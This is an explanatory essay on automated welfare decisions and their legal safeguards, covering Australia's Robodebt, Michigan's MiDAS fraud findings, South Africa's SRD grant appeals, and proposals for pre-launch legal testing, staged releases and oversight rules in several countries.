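Internal review gives her much less. A second official at the same agency reviews the decision, usually with the same file and manual. If that manual is Priya's, it has no rule that makes the hospital relevant. The UK right to human intervention on request has a similar limit, because the human may be another official with the same instructions. An independent tribunal, however, can read the words "without good reason" in the Act and rule that the manual is wrong.

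An ombudsman investigating a complaint can look for a pattern across thousands of files, which a tribunal hearing one case seldom does. But the ombudsman can usually only recommend a change.

### What has to happen before an appeal helps

People can challenge a decision only if they learn about it in time. If the letter goes to an online account that a hospital patient can't open, the appeal period may end before the patient reads it.

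The letter also has to give the right reasons. Suppose the agency writes that it stopped her supplement because she did not report a rise in income within 14 days. She knows she did not report it in time, so unless she has read the Act, she will probably conclude that the decision is correct. When an agency applies the wrong rule and explains it in its letters, people check their cases against that rule. The agency may therefore receive very few appeals even when all its decisions are unlawful.

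People affected by a decision need to be able to appeal without a lawyer, a smartphone or enough savings to cover a month's rent. They may also need a hearing before the decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients were entitled to a hearing before the state stopped their payments, partly because people without money for food are badly placed to argue their case.

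These losses multiply. Suppose the agency unlawfully stops 100 supplements. If 80 people read the letter in time, half of them realise that something is wrong, and half of those appeal, the tribunal hears 20 cases. If it decides 80% of them correctly, 16 people get their money back. A tribunal that decided every case correctly would help only four more.

The tribunal also has to re-examine the evidence, including facts the software never had. If it finds that the agency's rule is wrong, somebody has to apply that ruling to the other 84 people. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed to do this for more than two years.

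### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Department of Human Services started Robodebt in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010. The government counts more than 500,000 victims, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the public inquiry into the scheme and reported in July 2023.

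The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records typically gave a total for the year, so the department divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, then lost his job and lived on benefits from January to June with no earnings. If his employer's tax record covers the full year, averaging spreads the A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. He then appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight he was on benefits, so the software calculates a debt even though he reported everything correctly.

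The average is right for somebody with steady earnings all year, but many welfare recipients don't have them, since people often claim benefits because their work has stopped or varies from week to week. According to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging as the department used it neither produced accurate results nor complied with the income provisions of the Social Security Act. The Act required actual fortnightly income. An average did not prove that a person owed anything, so a debt based only on averaging had no lawful basis even if the amount happened to be correct.

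Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised in late 2014 that the proposal was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year left out the need to change the law.

### Fewer checks and many more cases

Before Robodebt, staff used the same tax data to find possible overpayments. They investigated about 20,000 cases a year, and could ask an employer for payroll records when the figures didn't match. Robodebt moved most of this work to recipients. From 2016 they received letters asking them to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figures, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't find their old payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly across the year and produced a debt, normally without an official checking it.

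By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as it had previously started in a whole year. One budget measure alone covered 866,857 possible discrepancies, according to extracts from the commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia. Reviewing each of the 20,000 weekly cases for ten minutes would have occupied about 111 officials full time, which is feasible for a large department. But whether a debt existed depended on payslips, and nobody can obtain five-year-old payslips from a former employer in ten minutes.

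Replacing the automation with officials would not have made the scheme lawful either. In the first phase, before the online system, staff handled the cases and also used averaging where they lacked better information, so they produced unlawful debts too, though more slowly.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the automated averaging used to raise debts was unlawful. He told The Canberra Times after the inquiry that he had known "pretty much from the beginning" that he was right and that the issue was simple. The appeal worked by the conditions above, because a recipient challenged the debt and Carney, who was independent, examined the evidence and ruled on the method as well as the amount.

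The department accepted the result in that case and went on averaging in others. This was easy because the tribunal did not publish first-level social security decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers could not read Carney's reasoning, and because his ruling did not bind the department in later cases. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second level, where it would probably have received a public and more authoritative ruling, but it chose not to. When Carney and other members ruled against averaged debts again, the department again accepted the results and kept averaging.

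An agency that believes a tribunal is wrong can properly appeal. If it neither appeals nor changes its practice, it is in effect keeping an unlawful rule at the small cost of refunding the few people who challenge its decisions, while everyone else goes on paying.

Complaints did not stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 after heavy public criticism. He recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not decide whether averaging was lawful, and the department later used his report to defend the scheme. Holmes found the "ineffectiveness" of the institutional checks, including the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal, disheartening. In 2025 the Ombudsman went further when investigating the jobseeker cancellations and examined whether the decisions complied with the Act.

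### The court cases and the repayments

Legal aid lawyers challenged the method in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt and reduced it to zero, which left the court with no live dispute about the method. The second case, for Deanna Amato, succeeded because the department had already taken her tax refund and she sought a ruling on whether that was lawful. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared the decision behind her debt invalid.

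The government announced that month, thirty-two months after Carney's first decision, that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. An agency can keep using an unlawful method for a long time by settling with whoever sues, so courts need a way to decide whether the method is lawful even after the agency has paid the person who challenged it.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging. When the Federal Court approved the settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of that from about 381,000. The government paid A$112 million in compensation on top of refunding the money. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after lawyers relied on evidence that the inquiry had uncovered.

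Community Legal Centres Australia reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the commission recommended the department respond properly to tribunal decisions. It also warned that debt letters still gave little information about how a person had come to owe money. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one, with a panel that can issue guidance decisions on questions that affect many cases. This should make a ruling like Carney's harder to ignore, though someone must still bring a case that raises the question.

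### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Until August 2015, it could find without any official taking part that a person had committed fraud.

The software compared employers' wage records with unemployment claims to find discrepancies, some several years old. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a longer period and so show a false discrepancy. It then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the person failed to answer within about ten days, or picked certain answers, the software recorded fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

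Michigan law treats a false statement as fraud only if the person made it intentionally. An unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent, especially when the agency sent it to an online account that the person stopped using after finding work. Sending notices to unused accounts also undermined the appeals, because people had 30 days to challenge a finding and many learned of it only when they found money missing from their pay.

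Claimants and a labour union sued the agency in federal court in 2015, and under pressure from that case and from members of Congress it re-examined its fraud findings. For the period from October 2013 to August 2015, it reported two groups:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

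In total, roughly 44,000 of the 62,784 accusations (70%) were wrong. Many accounts give a higher figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 automated findings.

All these percentages are shares of fraud findings, so they do not mean that MiDAS got 85% of unemployment claims wrong. Most claims never led to an accusation. A reversal also did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money, since some people had been overpaid through an honest mistake, which is not fraud.

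Even when officials took some part in the decision, 44% of fraud findings proved wrong on review. This was about half the error rate for cases the software finished alone. Human involvement may have helped, but the figures cannot establish that, because staff probably dealt with a different mix of cases.

The agency settled the federal case in 2017 and reported refunds of about US$21 million that year. In a separate case, claimants sought damages for harm they had suffered in the meantime, such as bankruptcy and ruined credit. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that people may sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October, seven years after the claimants filed the case.

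The decision to reopen every finding exposed the scale of the problem. If the agency had looked only at people who appealed on time, it would have missed those who never saw a letter.

### South Africa's appeals and the same databases

Far more people appeal against decisions on South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant. The government introduced it in 2020 for adults with little or no income, and it pays about eight million people R370 (some US$23) a month. Applicants must have an income below R624 a month, which software checks monthly against government databases and deposits into their bank accounts.

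The bank check adds up deposits regardless of what they are for. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who had failed the check described about 230 payments, of which 51 were money they were holding for somebody else. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for church members and sometimes used the respondent's account to receive the payments. Others had received a loan for food, or money to travel to a job interview. The official reason for such a rejection, "alternative income source identified", does not specify which deposit caused it.

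An appeal should be the remedy here, because the applicant is often the only person who knows what a deposit was for. But regulation 6(c) barred people from submitting any evidence they had not supplied with the original application, and the online form gave them nowhere to upload it. Howson and colleagues describe the appeal as a rerun of the same automated bank and database checks. The regulations provided for an independent tribunal, but it could not consider applicants' new evidence. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that the appeal process was also online-only.

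In January 2025 a judge of the High Court in Pretoria declared the online-only applications, the database checks and the bank verification unconstitutional and invalid. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money the person has a legal right to receive. A loan or a gift from a relative is neither, so the bank check involved a rule error even when it read the account accurately.

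Both sides had accepted that the government's databases were unreliable. Judge Twala called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date. He also found that the checks were improperly aimed at keeping the number of recipients within a budget. The state had conceded that the appeal process was too narrow, and Twala deleted the word "not" from regulation 6(c) so that applicants "may submit" new evidence.

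The government obtained leave to appeal, which in South Africa ordinarily suspends a court's order. At the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, its lawyers argued that the online system was the only practical way to deal with about 15 million people, and that replacing it with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". Damons's *South Africa* (2026), a report of the hearing, also says the lawyers accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have their information corrected.

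Asking for a correction works when the record is wrong. If a database still lists a man as a student two years after he left university, he can ask the university fund to update it, and the tribunal can check again. This does not help the daughter of the woman who sews, because her bank recorded the deposits correctly. There is nothing to update, and another check of the same account will produce the same rejection.

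The worry about capacity is more serious. Jason Brickhill, counsel for the two organisations that brought the case, told the court that people lodge a million appeals a month. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 1,300 full-time officials. But many of these appeals probably have the same cause. If the software stopped treating every deposit as income, or if the application asked people to explain large deposits, there would be fewer wrong rejections and fewer appeals to read. The grant itself is harder to fund. The Treasury estimated that the relief the organisations wanted, including a larger grant and a higher income limit, would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year.

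The court reserved its judgment. It had still not ruled by 25 November 2026, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026), and the government is holding back its plan for a permanent income grant until the court rules.

### One success rate, two explanations

South African appeals almost always fail. The Citizen reports that the authorities approved only about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals in one financial year. It gives the success rate as around 2%, but its numbers come to nearer 1%. The official responsible for the appeals presented the low rate as a sign that the checks worked, saying that most appellants now realised appealing "may not yield positive results". *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Brickhill told the court that 99% of appeals fail and called the figure a "massive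 red flag".

The figure fits both explanations. Almost every appeal would deserve to fail if the software were nearly perfect, but almost every appeal would also fail if the software were often wrong and the appeal repeated its checks. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy unless the appeal includes something the first decision lacked. Brickhill's reading rests on the other evidence, mainly the state's concessions about the databases and the narrow appeal.

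How often the software wrongly rejects people is less certain, and the published estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 35% wrongly rejected | People estimated to be eligible who had claimed, in a 2021 research report that the court papers cite |
| 71.7% wrongly excluded | Surveyed adults below a poverty line who had missed the grant in at least one of three months |
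| 90% of exclusions wrong | Exclusions among 900 surveyed people below the same poverty line |

The 35% came partly from officials' accounts that the employment data were one to two years out of date. It is a share of eligible people, so it does not mean that 35% of rejections are wrong. The 71.7% comes from Howson and colleagues, who work for the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the organisations that sued. They judged eligibility from what people told them about their income. They also deliberately looked for poor people who had gone without the grant, so one would expect many wrongful exclusions in their sample. A briefing by the Institute for Economic Justice (2025) gives the 90% as the share of "all exclusions". That claim is broader than such a sample can support, because the sample leaves out applicants above the poverty line whom the software rejected correctly.

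In the survey, 84% of respondents who had applied for the grant had appealed at least once, and only 5.3% had ever won. Men, people with poor internet access, people without higher education and people who had applied on someone else's phone were less likely to appeal. Some respondents had given up after watching their neighbours try, and one told the interviewers, "The appeal doesn't change anything." People who don't appeal because they expect it to fail have not accepted that the decision was right.

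### What appeal figures can and can't establish

Appeal figures alone don't show how many decisions were wrong. Suppose Mara's agency stops 10,000 supplements, 300 people appeal, and the tribunal rules for 180 of them. Some of the 97% who did not appeal may also have received wrong decisions, and the 60% success rate covers only the people who appealed.

If the tribunal decided every case correctly, at least 180 of the stops were unlawful. The number could be as high as 9,880, because only the 120 stops upheld on appeal are known to be lawful. The unlawful share could therefore be anywhere from 1.8% to 98.8%, and the appeal figures alone cannot narrow that range.

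The 60% could be far too high for the whole group, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, and lawyers and advice centres tend to take on cases they expect to win. It could also be too low, because people who were in hospital, or who cannot read official letters easily, may have the best reasons for missing a deadline and be the least able to appeal. The agency can also lower the figure without improving the software, by conceding before the hearing whenever it expects to lose, as the Australian department did with Masterton's debt. The tribunal then hears mostly the agency's better cases and reverses a smaller share of them.

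Tribunals also reverse decisions for different reasons. A tribunal might restore a payment because of an error in that case, because the recipient produced a document nobody had asked for, or because the rule itself was unlawful. An agency that records only "allowed" or "dismissed" loses the reason for the reversal, which is the most valuable information its appeals produce.

To estimate the share of unlawful stops, the agency has to examine the cases of people who did not appeal. Suppose careful auditors draw 300 of these 9,700 files at random, contact the recipients and find that 15 of the stops were unlawful. That is 5%, which suggests about 485 unlawful stops among the 9,700. Adding the 180 corrected on appeal gives about 665, or 6.7% of all 10,000. In this example, the tribunal's 60% is about nine times the error rate for all stops, but appeals have corrected only about a quarter of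 the unlawful ones.

If the auditors instead found that nobody had asked any of the 300 whether they had a good reason, they would not need to keep counting. Carney needed only one case to find the equivalent fault in Robodebt. The agency would then have to reopen every stop made under that rule, including those of people whose time to appeal had run out.

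## Legal checks before launch and the power to stop a system

Mara's agency could have found the missing words before it stopped any supplements. Reviewers, auditors and tribunals examine decisions the software has already produced. A lawyer who compares the software with the Act before launch can prevent the same mistake in all 10,000 cases, including those of people who would never have appealed.

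### Checking the rule before the first decision

The agency first needs legal authority to automate the decision. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), for Australian officials preparing new legislation, requires express statutory authority for any system that makes administrative decisions under an Act. If Mara's Act gives the power only to the director, the agency must ask Parliament for an amendment or leave the decision to an official.

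Next, lawyers and programmers trace the rules from the Act to the process, looking for the part that carries out each phrase. That part can be a person instead of a line of code, as long as the person has a form or a screen for the job. Here, nothing carries out "without good reason" or "may". Tracing from the code back to the Act would miss this omission, because every line of code, including the 14-day counter and the comparison with reported income, has a source in the Act.

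The agency then tests the software on cases whose answers lawyers have agreed in advance.

| Facts | Answer under the Act | What the faulty software does |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rise on day 10 | Continue | Continue |
| No report, and nobody has asked why | Ask the recipient | Stop |
| No report, in hospital for the whole fortnight | Continue | Stop |
| No report, no good reason, would lose her flat | An official chooses | Stop |
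| No report, no good reason, no hardship | An official chooses | Stop |

The Act gives the director a choice even in the easy cases in the last row, so the software probably cannot lawfully stop a supplement by itself. It can continue a payment, write to a recipient or refer a file.

The lawyers should work from the Act, without seeing the code or Priya's manual. They should write their answers separately, because people who encode the same law independently tend to produce different programs. If three lawyers disagree about when the 14 days begin, the director can settle the question in writing, so that a programmer does not decide it by accident while writing the code.

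A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions has 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. A computer can run them all in seconds, but lawyers have to work out the right answer for each. They could instead check 56 cases: one ordinary case, 10 that each change one condition, and 45 that each change a pair. If three lawyers each spend an hour on every case, the work takes 168 hours, or 28 lawyer-days of six hours. That is about a tenth of the 278 reviewer-days needed to review one run of 10,000 stops. A mistake that appears only when three unusual facts coincide could still get through.

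The agency can also use the trace after launch to see what to retest when the law changes. If Australia's employment department (DEWR) had kept a record linking the word "must" in section 42AF(2) to the automatic cancellation, its staff would have had to decide which part of the process gave effect to "may" when the wording changed in 2022.

### Releasing decisions in small batches

If the tests miss the good-reason fault and the agency releases all 10,000 stops at once, recipients lose 3 million in the first month, assuming each supplement is worth 300 a month.

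Now suppose a release limit holds the first batch to 100 people, and the software cannot issue another stop until lawyers have examined 20 of their files in full, including a phone call to each recipient. At an hour a file, this takes a little over three working days. The fault affects every stop, so even if the lawyers would notice it in only three files out of ten, the chance that they miss it in all 20 is 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%. The agency restores the 100 supplements and corrects the code. Even if the repair takes a month, recipients have lost at most 30,000, or 1% of the loss without the limit.

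The agency can spare those 100 people too by starting with a dry run, in which the software makes decisions but nobody sends them. Lawyers can still telephone the people the decisions are about. A small real release should follow, because a dry run won't show whether people can open the letter or understand it.

Small batches are less likely to reveal faults that affect few people. If a mistake affects one stop in 100, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 stops contain no example of it. The agency should therefore pick its first recipients so that they cover every branch of the code and any group that the data might misrepresent, such as people whose names officials have transliterated.

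A permanent daily limit protects against sudden changes in how officials use a system. The US government terminated about six student records in all of 2024, then ordered terminations for 735 people in one afternoon in April 2025. A limit of 50 a day would have held back most of those terminations until someone lifted it. A determined manager would have done so, but would have had to record their name and a reason, which a court could later read.

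### Who can stop the system

Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel already requires legislation that authorises automated decisions to nominate a responsible person by position, usually a minister or the head of an agency. The law then typically treats the software's decisions as that person's own. This settles who is responsible for the decision about Mara, but it does little to stop a faulty run, because an agency head who is legally responsible for a million decisions may be among the last to hear about a fault.

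So the agency also needs an official closer to the system who can suspend it the same day, without permission from the managers whose savings depend on it. It should list in writing, beforehand, the events that oblige her to act, such as a tribunal ruling against the rule or a lawyer's written warning that the rule may be unlawful. DEWR took almost ten months to pause its cancellations after such a warning. With a written trigger, someone would have had to suspend them at once or sign a statement of why they should continue.

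Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. This duty doesn't cover simple rule-based software, and its starting date depends on the same postponement as the other rules for high-risk systems.

The effects of a suspension depend on the type of decision. If the agency suspends automated terminations of supplements, people keep their money and the state may overpay some of them. If it suspends automated approvals, new claimants get no supplement while they wait, so the agency needs staff who can take over or a way to pay people provisionally. It should also be able to switch off one rule and leave the others running, because an official who can only stop the whole system will be very reluctant to do so.

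### Rules in Finland, France and Canada

Finland, France and Canada have each turned parts of this sequence into binding rules, and Australia is considering it.

| Rules | Legal form | May software decide alone? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Statute | If no individual judgement remains to be made | In force since May 2023 |
| France | Statute and constitutional ruling | Yes, with conditions | In force since 2018 |
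| Canada | Government directive | At the two lower impact levels | In force since 2019, revised in 2025 |
| Australia, government plan | None yet | Undecided | Announced in July 2026 |
| Australia, Chaney's bill | Private member's bill | Generally not, for discretionary judgements | Introduced in September 2026 |

Finland legislated after its Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman found in 2019 that the tax administration's automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis. Under the 2023 amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a case only if it has judged in advance that nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the part that does. People must write the processing rules beforehand based on the applicable law, so authorities can't use machine learning that derives its own rules. Unless the software grants everything a person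 asked for, they must be able to request a free review decided by a human.

Companion amendments on information management require the authority to document the rules, monitor quality and publish a formal decision before it starts using the automation. Kela's 2025 decision on ending students' housing allowance is one such decision.

In Finland, Mara's agency could not have automated the stops, because deciding whether somebody had a good reason clearly requires individual consideration. But the authority itself makes that judgement in advance. An agency that had already left the words "without good reason" out of its version of the rule would conclude in good faith that it only had to apply a deadline, which needs no judgement. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice the omission, if the published decision is detailed enough to compare with the Act.

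France allows more automation and focuses on whether officials understand it. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, approved a provision that lets authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. It may not rely solely on an algorithm whose principles it must keep secret. People must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

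The Council added that the authority must master the processing and any changes to it well enough to explain in detail, and in terms the person affected can understand, how it was applied to them. It concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

An agency that could say only that its system "taught itself" the eligibility rules would fail this test. But officials can fully understand how a system works even when it applies the wrong rule. Mara's agency, for example, could explain exactly how its software compared the payroll data, counted 14 days and stopped her payments.

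French law also bars an authority from deciding by algorithm alone if the processing involves sensitive data, including health data. Under this rule, software that searched hospital records for evidence of a good reason would need a human to make the decision, but software that ignored hospitals altogether would not, even though it would still be unlawful under Mara's Act.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before launching a system. The questionnaire places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effects, which range from minor, brief and reversible at level I to very serious and permanent at level IV. From level II upwards, the department must have the system peer reviewed and publish the review or a summary before launch. Levels II and III require at least one outside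 expert or body to carry out the review, and level IV requires at least two. At levels III and IV a human must make the final decision, and the department needs a backup in case the system becomes unavailable. Departments must also involve their lawyers from the concept stage.

A wrongful stop that makes somebody lose her flat could be classed as level II or level III, and the level determines whether the agency needs a human such as Jonas to take part in the decision. Systems that score above 50% of the possible risk points fall into level III, but a department that reports enough protective measures has its score reduced by 15%. A score of 55% then becomes about 47%, which is level II, where software may decide alone.

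Peer review is the more promising part of the Canadian model for catching rule errors, because the reviewer examines the system instead of individual files. But a computer scientist may review the data and accuracy tests competently without reading the statute. The directive is also an internal government policy, so a person harmed by a breach can't rely on it in court as directly as on an Act.

### Australia's plan and Kate Chaney's bill

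Australia has many separate laws that permit automated government decisions but no general law on how to automate them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* counts 46 instances of primary legislation with such provisions. Only some contain safeguards.

In July 2023 the Robodebt commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both recommendations but has not carried them out, as the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney complained in a speech quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). On 20 July 2026 it published a list of AI priorities, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI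 regulation and policy* (2026) places shortly after a speech by the Prime Minister. One priority was to "develop a framework" to better regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* puts the Attorney-General in charge but gives no starting date or description of what agencies would have to do.

Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It grew out of her March policy paper, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026). She points out that the government's mandatory policy on AI does not cover rule-based software, which makes most automated decisions and produced the Robodebt debts. She proposes that every system have a risk assessment before launch and be listed on a public register. The government would also publish how each system works, including its weights and pre-launch test results. For high-risk uses,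 such as cancelling a welfare payment, a human would have to check the decision and could change it. An independent body such as the Ombudsman would enforce the rules.

Publishing the test results is the most useful of these ideas against rule errors. A welfare lawyer would notice immediately if none of the agency's test cases involved a good reason. Chaney allows for exceptions where publication would reveal commercial secrets or help people cheat, but wants to keep them to a minimum. An agency rarely has a good argument for hiding a test of what an Act means, since the Act is already public.

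The bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions, according to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament. It would regulate automation that other Acts authorise, without creating a new power to automate. The summary does not list the exceptions, which would determine which discretionary judgements agencies could still automate.

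Under current practice, an agency that wants to automate a discretionary decision should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before it asks for a provision to be drafted. Senate committees also examine whether the software might apply fixed criteria to decisions that need individual attention. These steps can discourage a bad provision but don't forbid it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists whether a person "has made reasonable efforts" among the questions that need judgement, and whether a person has a "good reason" is a similar question.

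Parliament can also weaken safeguards in a particular field. In June 2026, UTS (2026), a Sydney university, published a critique of a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. The critics objected that the bill did not limit automation to simple, non-discretionary decisions and removed many of the protections that apply when a human decides. Parliament passed the bill in August, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026). Even if Chaney's bill became law, a later Act could exempt a scheme from it.

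Chaney's demand for a human override comes largely from aged care. Assessors enter their clinical findings into a program that sets a person's level of support, and for most of a year nobody could change the result. Her March paper describes reviewers who could only reassess the person and enter the new information into the same program. The government has since allowed changes, but only where the result is "clearly incorrect", according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). That should help when a classification is obviously wrong, but it is less likely to help if the formula gives everyone with a certain condition slightly too little support, because each result will look normal beside the others.

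The bill's prospects are poor because, as Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* reports, the government is unlikely to support it while working on its own bill. OPAX records no stage after the second reading, on the day Chaney introduced the bill. Neither her paper nor OPAX's summary mentions a power for the Ombudsman to suspend a system. That power would be worth adding to either bill, because an auditor who finds an unlawful rule and can only report it may be unable to stop the next run.

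### Ben Green's case for institutional oversight

Chaney proposes that a human check high-risk decisions and an institution check the system. Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, argues that governments should make institutional checks their main safeguard and stop assuming that individual reviewers can provide that safeguard.

Green's survey found three approaches. Twenty of the 41 policies, all of them enacted or proposed legislation, restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation, as the GDPR does. Others stress that officials keep the discretion to override the software. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects to all three because they rely on people to oversee the software, which experiments suggest people do unreliably. He adds that such policies let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the junior official who approved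 the result.

His alternative has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, respects fundamental rights and can be trusted. If the agency intends to rely on human reviewers, it must provide evidence that they can do the job. Second, the agency publishes this justification, and may not use the algorithm until the justification has passed public review and been approved.

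Mara's agency would struggle at the first stage. It would have to compare its software with the Act to show that the software suited the decision. It would also need something like a trial, using files whose errors it already knew, to show that Jonas could oversee the software. Without that evidence, it would no longer be enough for the agency to say that an official checks every case.

One reply is that reviewers can catch mistakes that no assessment before launch will reveal, such as when this week's payroll record belongs to another woman. Green accepts much of this, since he doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight or ban algorithms, but he wants proof that reviewers catch such mistakes.

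In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a person in an automated system can also justify a decision, take responsibility for it or protect the dignity of whoever it affects. A reviewer who catches few errors might still be worth having if Mara can explain herself to him. But then the agency should specify which of these jobs it wants the reviewer to do, and Jonas can't do any of them well in 29 seconds a file.

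Green's burden of proof may also be uneven, because he asks for evidence before an agency introduces an algorithm, while nobody may have tested the process it would replace. If officials working alone make more unlawful decisions than the new system would, the review keeps the worse process in place for longer. The agency can address this by measuring how often each process produces unlawful decisions.

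Public approval is harder to defend as a check on legality. Australia's Cabinet considered Robodebt in 2015 without learning that the law would have to change, and members of the public reading a technical report might have missed this too. Approval would have helped only if the department had also been required to publish its lawyers' advice. The number of processes is also a problem, since Services Australia alone had more than 600 automated processes in 2024. Green's restriction to high-stakes decisions reduces that number, but somebody still has to decide which processes count as high-stakes.

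### Catala and law that a computer can run

Some researchers want to translate statutes into software more directly. In 2021, Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, a programming language for this purpose. The programmer copies a statute into the file and writes the code for each article directly beneath it, so that a lawyer can check the two together.

Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and Catala follows that structure. For Mara's supplement, a programmer would write the 14-day rule under one provision and mark "good reason" as an exception to it under another. If two exceptions apply to the same case, lead to different results and have no order of priority, the program reports a conflict. Ordinary code would typically apply whichever exception the programmer put first.

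Merigoux and his colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the core steps of translating Catala into simpler code preserve its meaning. This rules out one source of error, in which the computer runs something different from what the lawyer approved, but the lawyer and the programmer may still have misunderstood the statute.

When they encoded the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation. A later study by Raphaël Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux (2024) concerned dates. One month after 31 January could be 28 February or 1 March, and different software libraries give different answers. The researchers built a tool that finds calculations whose result depends on such a choice, ran it on a Catala version of French housing benefits, and found several ambiguities. The tool can show that the choice affects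 the result, but somebody with legal authority has to make it.

Catala would have run Mara's rule without error even if the exception had been left out. But the words "without good reason" would have appeared in the file with no code beneath them, and a lawyer reading line by line could hardly have missed them. Even with the exception coded, an official would still have to decide what counts as a good reason and whether to stop the payment. Catala therefore suits benefit formulas much better than discretionary powers.

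### Cost, delay and changes in the law

The legal tests cost little compared with reviewing every file, but a staged release also takes time. If the agency delays stopping 9,900 payments for a week, it pays out up to about 690,000 that it might otherwise have saved. Suppose a week of checking would find a fault that would otherwise last a year. The wait is then worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 2%, even if wrongly stopping a payment is no worse than wrongly continuing one. Since someone who loses a supplement can lose her home, a lower chance would be enough. None of this would be sensible for a one-line spelling change on a form, and the agency should be allowed to skip it in such cases.

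An agency that writes its own tests can also pass them without learning anything, as DEWR would have done with its release tests. An outside body could write some of the test cases and keep them secret until the test. Advice centres could contribute real cases in which tribunals had ruled against the agency. The outsiders would have to base their test cases on the statute, not the agency's manual.

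The most practical objection is that the law may change before the programmers have finished. Nearly 30 bills changed the content of Kela's benefits in 2025. A legislature can give programmers more time by setting a later start date, though the delay hurts people whom the new law would help. But a court ruling on what "good reason" means may apply immediately, including to decisions the agency has already made.

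In the meantime, the agency can switch off the affected rule and let officials handle those cases, if there are few enough of them. Three million changed decisions would overwhelm any staff, and the agency might have to keep paying people until the new code was ready. The Australian cancellations averaged eight or nine a week, so officials could easily have made the new choice by hand.
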